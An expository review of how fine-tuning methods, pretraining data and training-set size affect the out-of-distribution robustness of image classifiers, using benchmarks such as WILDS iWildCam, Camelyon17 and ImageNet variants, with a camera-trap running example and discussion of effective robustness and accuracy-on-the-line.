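# How fine-tuning strategy and training-set size affect the robustness of ImageNet-pretrained networks under distribution shift

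## The networks, the ways of training them, and what "shift" means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as 182 kinds of animal, or "tumour" and "no tumour". Almost all are now deep neural networks, which are stacks of layers with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training a network means adjusting its weights until its scores match the labels people have given to example pictures. A group with a new task seldom has enough labelled pictures to set millions of weights well, so it usually adapts a network that someone else has trained on a large general collection. This is called transfer learning. The adapted network's accuracy tends to drop on pictures from a new camera or another hospital.

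Wildlife monitoring is a good running example. Ecologists set up camera traps, which are static cameras triggered by heat or motion, and want software to identify the species in each frame. Suppose a team has 129,809 labelled frames from 243 cameras, or has had time to label only 1,370 frames. Both training-set sizes come from published experiments on the iWildCam dataset. In either case, the team will use its classifier on cameras that supplied none of the training images.

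### Backbone, head and pretraining data

All the layers except the last form the backbone, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer, the head, turns features into class scores. In the notation of Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, the output is

$$f_{v,B}(x) = v^\top g_B(x),$$

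where $g_B(x)$ is the feature vector that a backbone with weights $B$ computes from picture $x$, and $v$ holds the head's weights. The head is only a weighted sum, so it can use whatever the features record and nothing else. It is also small. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the picture), produces 2,048 features. A head for 182 species then has about 370,000 weights, against more than 23 million in the backbone. The main alternative to convolutional networks is the vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts the picture into square patches and computes how they relate; ViT-B/16 is a mid-sized one with patches 16 pixels wide.

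Pretraining is the earlier round of training that gives the backbone its weights. It usually uses ImageNet-1K, which has 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*). The larger ImageNet-21K has about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes. Companies have used even larger collections, including the 300 million images in Google's JFT-300M and a billion images from Instagram.

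Backbones also differ in what they had to predict during pretraining. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict each picture's class label. Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels. MoCo trains a network to match two altered copies of the same photo (cropped or recoloured) and to tell them from copies of other photos. DINO trains a student network, which receives both large and small crops, to reproduce the features that a teacher network computes from large crops. MSN hides part of a picture and trains the network to assign the masked picture to the same cluster as the unmasked version.

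CLIP belongs to a different family because it learns from about 400 million image-text pairs. It represents images and text in the same space, so a user can write a description of each class ("a photo of an ocelot") and use CLIP's vectors for those descriptions as a head. This zero-shot classifier needs no labelled images from the new task.

### Three ways to train on the new images

A pretrained network's head is built for its original classes, so it can't tell apart new ones such as agoutis and peccaries. The team replaces that head with a new one, usually initialized with random weights, and can then train the network in one of three basic ways.

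Training from scratch starts both the backbone and the head from random weights, so the network learns only from the labelled frames. Full fine-tuning starts the backbone from its pretrained weights and updates every layer. Linear probing freezes the pretrained backbone and trains only the head. LP-FT first trains the head by linear probing, then fine-tunes the whole network starting from that head.

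Kumar and colleagues point out that training from scratch and full fine-tuning minimise the same loss over the same weights. The two methods differ only in the weights' starting values. If the resulting networks behave differently on images from unfamiliar cameras, the starting values are responsible, because the labelled training images and the objective are identical.

Linear probing takes by far the least computation because the backbone never changes. The team can compute each picture's features once, store them, and fit an ordinary logistic regression. Full fine-tuning has to send every picture through all the layers, and send corrections back through them, on each pass over the data. The reference run for iWildCam in the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) makes 12 passes over the 129,809 frames in batches of 16, or about 97,000 updates of every weight in a ResNet-50. The same recipe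 on 1,370 frames would take about 1,000 updates. Training from scratch needs many more passes because it has to learn the features too. For one animal dataset, Kumar and colleagues compared a from-scratch run of 300 passes (450, according to another passage of their appendix) with a fine-tuning run of 20.

### Two shifts, and which one robustness refers to

The distribution of images shifts twice between pretraining and use. The first shift is from the pretraining data to the fine-tuning set, for example from web photographs of school buses and terriers to iWildCam's dim frames of a forest path. The second is from the fine-tuning set to the images met in use, for example from the 243 cameras in iWildCam's training data to new ones. In the fine-tuning literature, robustness means accuracy under the second shift. Ramanujan and colleagues separate the two shifts by varying the pretraining data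 while always fine-tuning on iWildCam and testing on cameras outside the fine-tuning set.

*WILDS* has a compact way of writing the step that counts for robustness. Let $P_d$ be the distribution of pictures and labels from camera $d$. Training and test data are then two mixtures,

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d,$$

with different weights $q_d$. In the camera-trap problem no camera has a positive weight in both. Accuracy on fresh pictures from the training mixture is in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and accuracy on the other mixture is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

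These formulas do not include the pretraining data. "Out-of-distribution" is relative to the fine-tuning set, so the backbone may well have been pretrained on similar images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) raises this problem about a test of paintings and cartoons, because ImageNet's collectors excluded such images but a backbone pretrained on Instagram has been trained on many of them. Nobody can say with confidence which images are new to CLIP.

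The difference between the pretraining data and the fine-tuning set affects robustness, even though it is not part of how robustness is defined. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on daytime photos and used at night. If it is trained from scratch, it may come to depend on daylight, whereas a pretrained backbone may supply features that hardly vary with lighting. Pretraining should help more when its data have more in common with the task. Kumar and colleagues accordingly used a backbone pretrained on unlabelled satellite images for their satellite task, so their results on it are weak evidence about how an ImageNet backbone would perform.

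Accuracy may fall on new cameras or hospitals because the new images are harder, rather than because of the shift. *WILDS* checks this for tumour detection by moving one of the ten slides from the test hospital into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rises from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity. There is no such check for iWildCam, only the argument that the test cameras were chosen at random and that the gap is too large to be due to chance. The reference ResNet-50 has a macro F1 score of 47.0 on new days at known cameras and 31.0 at unknown ones. Macro F1 gives rare and common species equal weight. Plain accuracy falls much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, presumably because common classes dominate it (about a third of all frames are empty).

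### The test beds

All the shifts below are natural, meaning that the test images are unmodified, with no artificial noise or blur. This definition follows *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020).

Five test sets measure shift from ImageNet-1K, the fine-tuning set in these experiments. ImageNet-V2 is the mildest shift. To build it, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo site and period, but accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Keeping only the easiest candidate images almost eliminated the drop, so this shift looks more like a small increase in difficulty than a change of content. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change the style of the images. Hendrycks and colleagues collected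 images such as paintings, toys and embroidery for ImageNet-R, and *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of black-and-white drawings. ObjectNet shows household and other objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes ImageNet-A as a set of ordinary photos left after removing every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. This filter left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photos. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet therefore does badly on the set by construction, so comparisons between that network and others on ImageNet-A are somewhat suspect.

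iWildCam and Camelyon17 both come from *WILDS*. Camelyon17 consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to detect tumour in slides from a hospital outside the training set; the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue. Both datasets have two sets of unfamiliar images, one meant for validation and one for the final test, and studies do not all report the same one. This can matter more than the choice of method. The Camelyon17 baseline, trained from scratch, gets 84.9% on the validation hospital and 70.3% on the test hospital, which the benchmark's makers picked for looking the most different. (Part of the gap arises because they stopped training at the point that did best on the validation hospital.) Over ten repetitions with different random seeds, the test figure also has a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so differences of two or three points on that hospital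 mean little without many runs.

The task in FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is to identify what a satellite image shows, such as a hospital, a road bridge or a shopping mall. *WILDS* splits the data by year and evaluates each world region separately. Kumar and colleagues instead train on a much smaller set of images from North America and test on images from Africa and Europe.

CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten everyday classes. CIFAR-10.1 is a replica drawn from the same source and, according to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), designed to minimize the shift from the original. STL is a separately collected dataset that shares nine of the classes and differs more from CIFAR-10.

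Living-17 tests whether a network can recognise new subtypes of the animals it was trained on. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, grouped ImageNet classes into 17 kinds of animal with four subtypes each, and put two subtypes in the training set and the other two in the test set. A network may learn "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and then have to recognise brown bears and polar bears. The change barely affected human annotators. Here, too, the backbone's pretraining data often include the test animals. Kumar and colleagues, for example, pretrain without labels on all of ImageNet, which includes polar bears.

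| Fine-tuning set | Classes | Labelled training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | V2: 10,000 replica photos; R: 30,000 renditions, 200 classes; A: 7,500 filtered photos, 200 classes; Sketch: 50,000 drawings; ObjectNet: new viewpoints, 113 shared classes |
| iWildCam | 182 (one is "empty") | 129,809 from 243 cameras | 14,961 from 32 new cameras (validation); 42,791 from 48 others (test) |
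| Camelyon17 | 2 | 302,436 from 3 hospitals | 34,904 from a fourth hospital (validation); 85,054 from a fifth (test) |
| FMoW, by year | 62 | 76,863 from before 2013 | 22,108 from 2016 onwards |
| FMoW, by continent | 62 | about 20,000 from North America | Africa and Europe |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | CIFAR-10.1: 2,000 replica pictures; STL: another source, 9 shared classes |
| Living-17 | 17 | about 40,000 | unseen subtypes of the same animals |

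### Few-shot and many-shot

Many-shot here means a full labelled dataset of roughly 100,000 images or more, such as the 129,809 camera-trap frames. Few-shot means a few images per class, or some thousands in all. A dataset can meet one of these few-shot criteria but not the other. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) uses subsets with rough totals between a thousand and some tens of thousands of images, and lets the number per class vary. Its ImageNet subsets have 1, 5 or about 13 images per class. Its Camelyon17 subsets have 3,000, 15,000 and 30,000 images in two classes, and even the smallest, which is few-shot by its total, has 1,500 images of each class.

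The iWildCam subsets contain 1%, 10% and 20% of the frames, with at least one from every class, which comes to 1,370, 12,973 and 25,931 images. In the smallest subset, one class (almost certainly the empty frames) has 480 of the 1,370 images. That leaves an average of about five for each of the other 181 classes, and some species have exactly one. For those species, the team in the running example would have a single photograph to train on, taken by one camera against one background.

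Several standard benchmarks fall between few-shot and many-shot. North American FMoW has about 20,000 training images, Living-17 about 40,000 and CIFAR-10 50,000, so results from them may not carry over to a team with 1,370 frames or one with 129,809. A backbone with supervised ImageNet-1K pretraining has already used all 1.28 million labels, which complicates few-shot tests on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues leave such backbones out of their few-shot comparison on that dataset.

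## How robustness is measured and compared

OOD accuracy alone is a poor way to tell whether a training method makes networks robust, because networks that do better on familiar images usually do better on unfamiliar ones too. Taori and colleagues give the example of one network that drops from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and another that drops from 90% to 76%. Judged only by OOD accuracy, the second network would seem more robust by one point, even though its accuracy falls by 14 points rather than 5. OOD accuracy is still a sensible basis for choosing a network for use. The camera-trap team, for example, could test its candidates on labelled frames from new cameras and keep the most accurate one.

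### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues measured the OOD accuracy that networks usually reach at a given ID accuracy. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts, and plotted each network's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on ImageNet. The 78 "standard" networks, trained on ImageNet-1K without special measures for robustness, fell almost exactly on a line. The line accounts for practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 (r² of 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (0.95). Newer architectures are more accurate than older ones on both ImageNet and the shifted test sets, but their accuracy under shift is no higher than the line predicts.

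Most proposed robustness techniques also left networks on the line. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, though its benefits were inconsistent. On ImageNet-V2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line and networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it, but a ResNet-101 trained on the 300 million images of JFT-300M was 0.2 points below. The gains on ImageNet-R were much larger, up to 29 points. ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because the way its images were filtered makes the relationship nonlinear. Networks weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and above that level each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

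*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to other tasks by testing more than 3,000 trained networks and simpler classifiers. Even nearest-neighbour methods and logistic regression followed the same lines as deep networks.

| Training images | Shifted test images | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 0.995 | 456 |
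| ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW, by year | later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

iWildCam has two rows because pretrained networks follow a line of their own there. On CIFAR-10 and FMoW, fine-tuned ImageNet networks sit on the same line as networks trained from scratch, only higher up.

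Networks also stay on the line when the size of the training set changes. When Miller and colleagues trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the images, accuracy fell but the same line still fitted (R² of 0.99). Taori and colleagues found the same when they cut ImageNet's images per class by factors of up to 32. If this holds for camera traps, labelling more frames from the same cameras should improve accuracy on new cameras only by about as much as the line predicts from the improvement on the old ones. Both experiments trained networks from scratch, though, so they are weaker evidence about a pretrained network fine-tuned on 1,370 frames.

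It is not obvious why there should be a line at all. Older theory only bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by some distance between the two distributions, which allows OOD accuracy to land almost anywhere when the shift is large. Miller and colleagues offer a toy model in which a line does appear. Take two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let the features of a picture form a Gaussian cloud around $y\mu$ with spread $s$ in each of $d$ directions. The shift moves the centre to $\alpha\mu + \kappa\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one, and changes the spread to $\gamma s$. A linear head with weights $v$ is right with probability $\Phi(v^\top\mu / s\lVert v\rVert)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Putting in the shifted centre and spread gives

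$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\kappa}{\gamma s}\cdot\frac{v^\top \Delta}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The last term depends on the component of a random direction along $v$. With $d$ features, this component is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the term almost disappears when there are thousands of features. That leaves a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, which is the same for every head.

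This argument holds only if $v$ is independent of $\Delta$. A backbone whose pretraining data resemble the shifted images may carry information about $\Delta$, which can put the network above the line. The shift must also preserve the shape of the cloud. Miller and colleagues tested this condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 test images. Noise with the same covariance as the images gave an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.44 for noise spread equally in all directions. Real image features are not Gaussian clouds, so the argument shows only how a line could arise.

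### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues use the line as a baseline and measure how far a network lies above or below it. The baseline OOD accuracy for a network with ID accuracy $x$ is

$$\beta(x) = \sigma(w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ undoes the logit, and $w$ and $b$ come from an ordinary linear regression on the standard networks. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% is as long a step as going from 50% to about 68%. Without it, a straight line could predict accuracies above 100%. (Miller and colleagues use $\Phi^{-1}$ instead, which has nearly the same shape.)

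Effective robustness is the network's OOD accuracy minus the baseline, and relative robustness is its OOD accuracy minus that of the network it would replace:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}), \qquad \tau = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\text{reference}}.$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that fitting the baseline to standard networks on the camera-trap task gives $w = 0.9$ and $b = -0.6$. A team tries a new training method, and the resulting network gets 80% on known cameras and 70% on new ones. The logit of 0.8 is 1.386, so the baseline is $\sigma(0.9 \times 1.386 - 0.6) = \sigma(0.648)$, or 65.6%, and $\rho = 70 - 65.6 = +4.4$ points. The team's current network gets 85% on known cameras and 72% on new ones, close to its baseline of 72.3%, so $\tau = 70 - 72 = -2$ points. The new network does better on new cameras than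 its ID accuracy predicts, but it would misidentify two more frames in every hundred from those cameras than the current network would.

Such cases are common in practice. On iWildCam, Singh and colleagues found that CLIP's zero-shot classifier has a $\rho$ of +8.5 points and a $\tau$ of −23.2 against a network pretrained with MSN and adapted on all the frames. The classifier's accuracy drops little under the shift because it is low to begin with. Taori and colleagues therefore count a method as useful only if both numbers are positive. The results also depend on when robustness is measured. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that a pretrained network's $\rho$ rises and then fades during fine-tuning.

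Studies define effective robustness differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. A network on the invented baseline above would score 0.74 at 60% ID accuracy and 0.89 at 90%, so the ratio rises with ID accuracy even when a network does no better than the baseline. The ratio is therefore a fair measure only for networks with about equal ID accuracy, a comparison that the 2026 study also makes. *CNS-Bench* (2025) controls for ID accuracy without computing a score for each network. Larger DeiT III vision transformers had higher OOD accuracy, but after controlling for ID accuracy, larger size was no longer associated with higher OOD accuracy (partial correlation of −0.36).

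### Where the line fails

Effective robustness is reliable only when the baseline fits the standard networks well. Singh and colleagues report an R² of 0.94 for their ImageNet baseline and 0.96 for iWildCam, but only 0.50 for Camelyon17, where the baseline differs from the standard networks' actual accuracies by 3.4 points on average. An effective robustness of two or three points on that dataset is therefore within the baseline's error, and Singh and colleagues advise giving more weight to $\tau$, which needs no fit. Miller and colleagues saw the same problem in networks trained from scratch. Among those with 95% accuracy on the known hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging ten runs of each network did not remove the spread.

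ID and OOD accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 by the benchmark's creators, froze the backbones, and retrained the heads for one to ten epochs with ten random seeds. For nearly every backbone, the heads with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so they also trained sets of 24 heads with a penalty that discouraged the heads in a set from relying on the same features. These heads covered a much wider range of ID accuracy and clearly showed OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose, as well as a region where both rose together. Four of five other datasets also showed some inverse correlation under ordinary training.

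The likely cause is a feature that helps on the training source but misleads elsewhere, such as a background that goes with one species at the old cameras and another at the new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to turn the correlation negative. When Teney and colleagues kept only the heads trained for ten passes and pooled all ten backbones, the decline disappeared and the networks formed a vertical strip, with equal ID accuracy but varied OOD accuracy. Comparing only networks trained to their best ID accuracy would produce just this strip, which would explain why earlier studies missed the decline.

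More recently, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) showed that a strong overall correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can hide a negative one within the same test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. In Terra Incognita, another camera-trap dataset, the correlation is 0.89 over all 6,122 images from the unseen location but −0.77 on 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest look more like the training images, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. For chest X-rays from an unseen hospital system, the correlation is 0.86 overall and −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images.

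Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of networks and measured the correlation with another, so the negative correlations are not a fluke of the networks used in the search. Random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation, and the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The search does not always find a large subset. In PACS, a dataset that shifts from photos and paintings to sketches, the largest clearly negative subset had only 250 of 3,929 images. The finding seems solid, and it matters to a camera-trap team that cares about night-time animals, because a network can have a $\rho$ of zero or better on the average frame from new cameras while getting worse on the infrared ones.

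Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, go further and argue that a dataset on which in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy fall on a line cannot test whether networks rely on misleading features, because a shift that exposed such reliance would break the line. Most of the leading benchmarks fail by that standard. The argument seems right about misleading features but too strong as a general verdict, since average accuracy on a benchmark is still useful to a team whose new cameras resemble the benchmark's test cameras.

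Results on one shifted test set may also fail to carry over to another. In language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) found no clear relation between scores on different out-of-distribution test sets after controlling for in-distribution performance. This may not hold for image networks, but the finding is a reason to distrust a single average over ImageNet-V2, R, A, Sketch and ObjectNet.

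### Which networks set the baseline

A $\rho$ of zero means "as robust as the standard networks", but studies differ in which networks they treat as standard. Taori and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues use networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K and then adapted to each task, so their baseline already includes any benefit from that pretraining. They exclude CLIP, whose pretraining images are unknown, from the standard set. On iWildCam, where pretrained networks fall on their own line, the same network could have a clearly positive $\rho$ against one baseline but not against the other.

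Which network looks more robust can depend on the choice of ID test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP-type networks trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photos. The YFCC networks looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set and ImageNet-V2 the shifted one, but the ImageNet networks looked more robust when held-out YFCC images were the ID test set. A network scores lower on an ID test set that does not match its training data, so the baseline predicts too low a score for it on the shifted images.

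Shi and colleagues' remedy is to control for both ID accuracies at once, $x$ on one test set and $y$ on the other, which turns the line into a plane:

$$\beta(x, y) = \sigma(w_x \,\text{logit}(x) + w_y \,\text{logit}(y) + b).$$

Adding the extra variable to the fit raised R² on ImageNet-R from 0.22 to 0.98 for networks trained on ImageNet, on 15 million image-text pairs from the web collection LAION, or on mixtures of the two. Any extra variable improves a fit somewhat, but this increase is too large to be explained by that alone. The average $\rho$ of the LAION networks fell from 6.0 points to zero. For publicly released CLIP-type networks trained on LAION, which were not used in the fit, $\rho$ on ImageNet-R fell from 39.8 to 7.5 points, so they kept some advantage.

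The revised measure requires test images from every network's training distribution, so it can't be used for the original CLIP. It is also narrower than what a practitioner may want to know. If a network does well on drawings because its pretraining data included many of them, the plane may account for the advantage, and the measure would then not count it as robustness, even though a team that downloads the network still gets the higher accuracy.

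### Choosing settings without the shifted images

The usual rule is to choose training settings, such as the learning rate and when to stop, using ID validation images, and to use the shifted test images only for the final measurement. This matches the position of the team in the running example, which has no labelled frames from its future cameras and so could not use them to choose a network.

Breaking the rule can make equally good methods appear very different. Accuracy on Camelyon17's test hospital has a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs, so if accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten runs will on average be about 10 points above the mean. A researcher who tries ten settings of a new method, keeps the one that does best on the test hospital and compares it with a single run of an old method would on average report a gain of about 10 points even if the new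 method had no effect. The selected network is better on that hospital's slides, but there is little reason to expect it to be better at another hospital. Few-shot comparisons are often even noisier.

A method that gets more tuning attempts has an advantage, so comparisons need one selection rule for all methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method without a stated selection rule is incomplete. When they tested methods designed for unseen domains under common conditions, carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best of them. Pretraining can also leak information about the test domain, though less visibly. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the standard task definition requires an unseen test domain but does not mention pretrained weights.

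Teney and colleagues stress that when higher ID accuracy comes with lower OOD accuracy, choosing networks by ID accuracy discards those that do best on shifted images, so a study that does this can never discover the trade-off. Singh and colleagues accept this limitation to keep their comparison fair. One compromise is to choose networks using a separate set of OOD images, such as those from Camelyon17's validation hospital, but this requires extra labels. Even choosing by ID accuracy can require more labels than a small team has. For iWildCam, Singh and colleagues tuned on 7,314 labelled validation frames, even for networks trained on only 1,370 frames.

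## Pretrained or from scratch: when pretraining helps under shift

A team with labelled images first has to decide whether to start from pretrained weights or train from scratch. By the late 2010s, most computer-vision groups used pretrained weights by default because ImageNet pretraining had improved results on many tasks. The first serious challenge to this practice came from object detection, the task of drawing a box around each object in an image and naming it.

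### An early dispute

He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained the same detector from ImageNet weights and from random weights on COCO, a collection of about 118,000 photographs with roughly seven labelled objects in each. They measured average precision (AP), which reflects how well a detector finds objects and places boxes around them. After 180,000 training steps, a typical schedule for fine-tuning, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 AP and the randomly initialised one 36.8. After 540,000 steps, they scored about the same, at 41.1 and 41.3.

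To train from scratch, the detector needed only longer training and a normalization method that works with small batches. Comparisons usually leave out the training that the pretrained backbone had already received, about a hundred passes over 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, so tripling the number of steps for the random start is not necessarily an unfair advantage. He and colleagues concluded that pretraining mainly speeds up training, and that a group with enough data and computing power can do without it.

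Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) replied in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They accepted that pretraining may not improve accuracy on ordinary test images, and looked for other benefits. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, pretraining cut the typical gap between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy from 13.3 to 3.6 percentage points. When they replaced varying shares of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, pretraining cut the error rate, averaged over all levels of corruption, from 28.7% to 15.9%. Longer training could not replace pretraining here, because a network trained long enough on wrong labels memorizes them.

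Their test with unequal class sizes is closer to the camera-trap problem, where some species have thousands of frames and others only a few. With 5,000 images in the largest CIFAR-10 class and 250 in the smallest, pretraining reduced the error rate from 23.7% to 8.0%. ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, but removing 153 related classes from the pretraining data raised the error by only about two points.

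The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because one studies detection on large photographs and the other studies classification on tiny ones. Neither measured accuracy under a natural shift. The benefit of pretraining when labels are wrong also has limits. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) found that ImageNet features deteriorate during fine-tuning when 60% of the labels are wrong, whereas self-supervised pretraining on the task's own images holds up better.

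### Two lines for camera traps

In 2021, Miller and colleagues found that on iWildCam, the trend line for ImageNet-pretrained networks lies above the one for networks trained from scratch. A pretrained network therefore does better on new cameras than a from-scratch network with the same score on the old ones. Ramanujan and colleagues later reproduced both lines and found a clear gain even from a backbone pretrained on only 25,000 images.

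On FMoW and CIFAR-10, by contrast, pretraining only moves networks further up the from-scratch line, as a larger training set does. If extra frames from the same cameras also only move networks along that line on iWildCam, they would not make a from-scratch network as robust as a pretrained one.

Miller and colleagues suggest that camera traps are a special case because of viewpoint. Photographers took the ImageNet pictures from many angles, while a fixed camera has only one, so pretraining on ImageNet may help a backbone tolerate changes of angle that the iWildCam training frames hardly contain. Satellite images are all taken from above, which would leave less to gain on FMoW. This is a conjecture, and the size of the iWildCam gap is uncertain because the from-scratch networks scatter widely around their line. The pretrained line also seems to move with weight decay, a training setting that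 pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step.

### Which predictions depend on the starting weights

Cohen-Wang and colleagues have a more general explanation for why pretraining adds robustness on one shift and none on another. They begin with a case simple enough to solve exactly, a linear classifier on fixed features. Each training image is a vector $x$ of $d$ features with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Training starts from weights $w_{\text{init}}$, random or pretrained, and uses gradient descent to reduce the logistic loss

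$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x}\right).$$

With learning rate $\eta$, each step adds to the weights

$$\eta \sum_{(x,y)} \frac{y}{1 + e^{y\,w^\top x}}\; x.$$

The fraction in front of each $x$ is a number, so every step is a weighted sum of training images. If the set of all such sums, $W$, does not fill the feature space, some directions are at right angles to every training image.

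The part of $w$ that lies in those directions never changes, because every step stays inside $W$. It doesn't affect the training loss either, since $w^\top x$ for a training image depends only on the part of $w$ inside $W$. Within $W$ the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, $w^*$, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches that point from any start. Training therefore ends at

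$$\hat{w} = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}},$$

where the last term is the part of the starting weights at right angles to the training data.

To see what this means for a new image, split its features into a part $x_W$ inside $W$ and a part $x_\perp$ at right angles to it. The score is

$$\hat{w}^\top x = w^{*\top} x_W + w_{\text{init}}^\top x_\perp.$$

The second term is zero when the new image lies inside $W$, so pretraining makes a difference only for images with some component that the training images lacked.

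In an invented example, one feature measures an animal's body shape and another measures glare from an infrared flash. Glare is zero in every training frame because the team labelled only daytime pictures. Training brings the body-shape weight to 2 from any starting value and leaves the glare weight unchanged. A night frame of an ocelot (class $+1$) has a body-shape value of 0.5 and a glare value of 3. If the glare weight started at a random value of −0.5, the score is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 3 = -0.5$, and the classifier is wrong. If pretraining had set that weight to zero, the score would be $+1$, which is correct.

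The theorem requires conditions that real fine-tuning often violates. The loss must have a minimum, but it has none when a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, because the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow. The untouched part of the weights still stays fixed, but it has less and less effect on the predictions as the rest grows. Small training sets are especially likely to be separable. With 1,370 frames and ResNet-50's 2,048 features, at least 678 directions remain untouched, but the classes are almost certainly separable.

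The theorem also assumes no weight decay. Weight decay would shrink the untouched part at every step, which may be why it moved the iWildCam line, though this is a guess. Full fine-tuning also changes the features themselves, which the theory of feature distortion addresses.

Taken literally, the theorem would even be wrong for iWildCam. The full 129,809 frames probably span all 2,048 features, so the starting weights would have no influence on a linear head, yet pretraining clearly matters there. The theorem is more useful for suggesting a hypothesis about deep networks, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested.

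### In-support and out-of-support shifts

The hypothesis distinguishes two kinds of shift. A shift is in-support if every image that could turn up in use could also reasonably have turned up in the fine-tuning set, and only the frequencies differ. Suppose that 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and that the pattern is reversed in use. A network that relies on the background will fail, even though the new images contain nothing unfamiliar. A shift is out-of-support if some images in use could not reasonably have come from the fine-tuning distribution, such as night frames for a network fine-tuned only on daytime ones. According to the hypothesis, pretraining can help a network extrapolate to unfamiliar images but cannot correct a bias in the fine-tuning set.

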